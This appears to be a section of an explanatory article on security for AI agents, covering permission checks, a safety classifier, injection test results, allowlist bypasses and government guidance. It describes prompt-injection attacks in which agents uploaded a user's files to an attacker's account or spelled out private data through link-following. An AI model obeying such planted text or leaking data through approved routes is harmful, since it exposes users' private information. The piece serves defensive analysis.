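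About half of those who used Claude Code at the command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking permission, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In a study funded by Anthropic, 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task, and researchers replaced one ordinary request on their screens with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers may be more careful with their own projects,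 since the testers were working on someone else's code and knew they were in a study.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic says it never approves exfiltration, but it can only block exfiltration that it detects. Auto mode reduces interruptions as well as risk, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes.

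Before that change, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, had run 72 injection scenarios ten times on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and no attempt succeeded. With permission checks off and no added safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but it shows almost nothing about what auto mode added. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, not against the classifier. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

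Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission requests but wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He worries about a software package whose instructions include running a helper program that steals data before the tests. Running a helper looks like part of the job, as it did in Khan's test of the Cline attack. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

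### Approved sites that leak

Another defense limits which addresses an agent may contact. These rules are deterministic, but an attacker may find a permitted address that can be used in the attack. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes several demonstrations from 2026. In one, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor planted text containing the attacker's key for that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

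Ayush Paul found a gap in the tool that Claude's chat product uses to open web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, to keep the model from putting private data into an address it made up. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul made a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links in order. The attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

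Engineers could fix both gaps because they could identify the exact rule that had failed. The table below compares the main measures by what makes the decision and how each can fail.

| Measure | What decides | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and FIDES policies | Fixed rules | A missing rule or a wrong label |
| Google's block on outside images | A fixed rule | Data leaves by another route |
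| Google's injection classifiers | A model | The attacker finds new wording |
| Google's confirmation requests | The user | The user approves from habit |
| Lockdown Mode | Fixed rules | False answers, or an app left connected |
| Lists of approved sites | Fixed rules | An approved site passes data on |
| Auto mode | A model | The harmful action looks like part of the job |

### Government advice and slow adoption

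On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend least privilege (only the access a task requires), human approval, isolation, and control flows that developers define in advance. CaMeL is one way to implement such control flows.

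In the agencies' example, a company lets an agent handle procurement. To avoid friction, it gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises one minor tool then gains all of that access and can approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did the work. The agencies advise checking permissions each time an agent acts and considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all.

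Much of this is ordinary security practice, but it conflicts with what makes agents attractive. An assistant that can't see sensitive email or change anything important is of little use to an executive. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI aims at executives among others, removes many of the features that a busy person would want an agent for. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many customers have switched it on.

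Writing policies is another obstacle. A rule about sending email requires a record of who may read each document, and a rule about payments requires a list of genuine suppliers. Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies, but they were working with a benchmark whose tools and attacks were known. A company that connects a new service every month would have to keep revising its rules and labels, and each mistake would either block legitimate work or leave an opening for attacks.

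Better models lose fewer tasks under CaMeL, which makes strict limits more practical. But they also resist more of the standard attacks without any limits, as GPT-5.5 did, so the limits look less necessary to a customer who sees only the benchmark score.

Some restrictions avoid most of these drawbacks. Willison suggests that any passwords or keys a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. A developer can do this without writing a policy for every tool or approving every command, and any credentials an attacker stole by fooling the agent would give access only to a test account.
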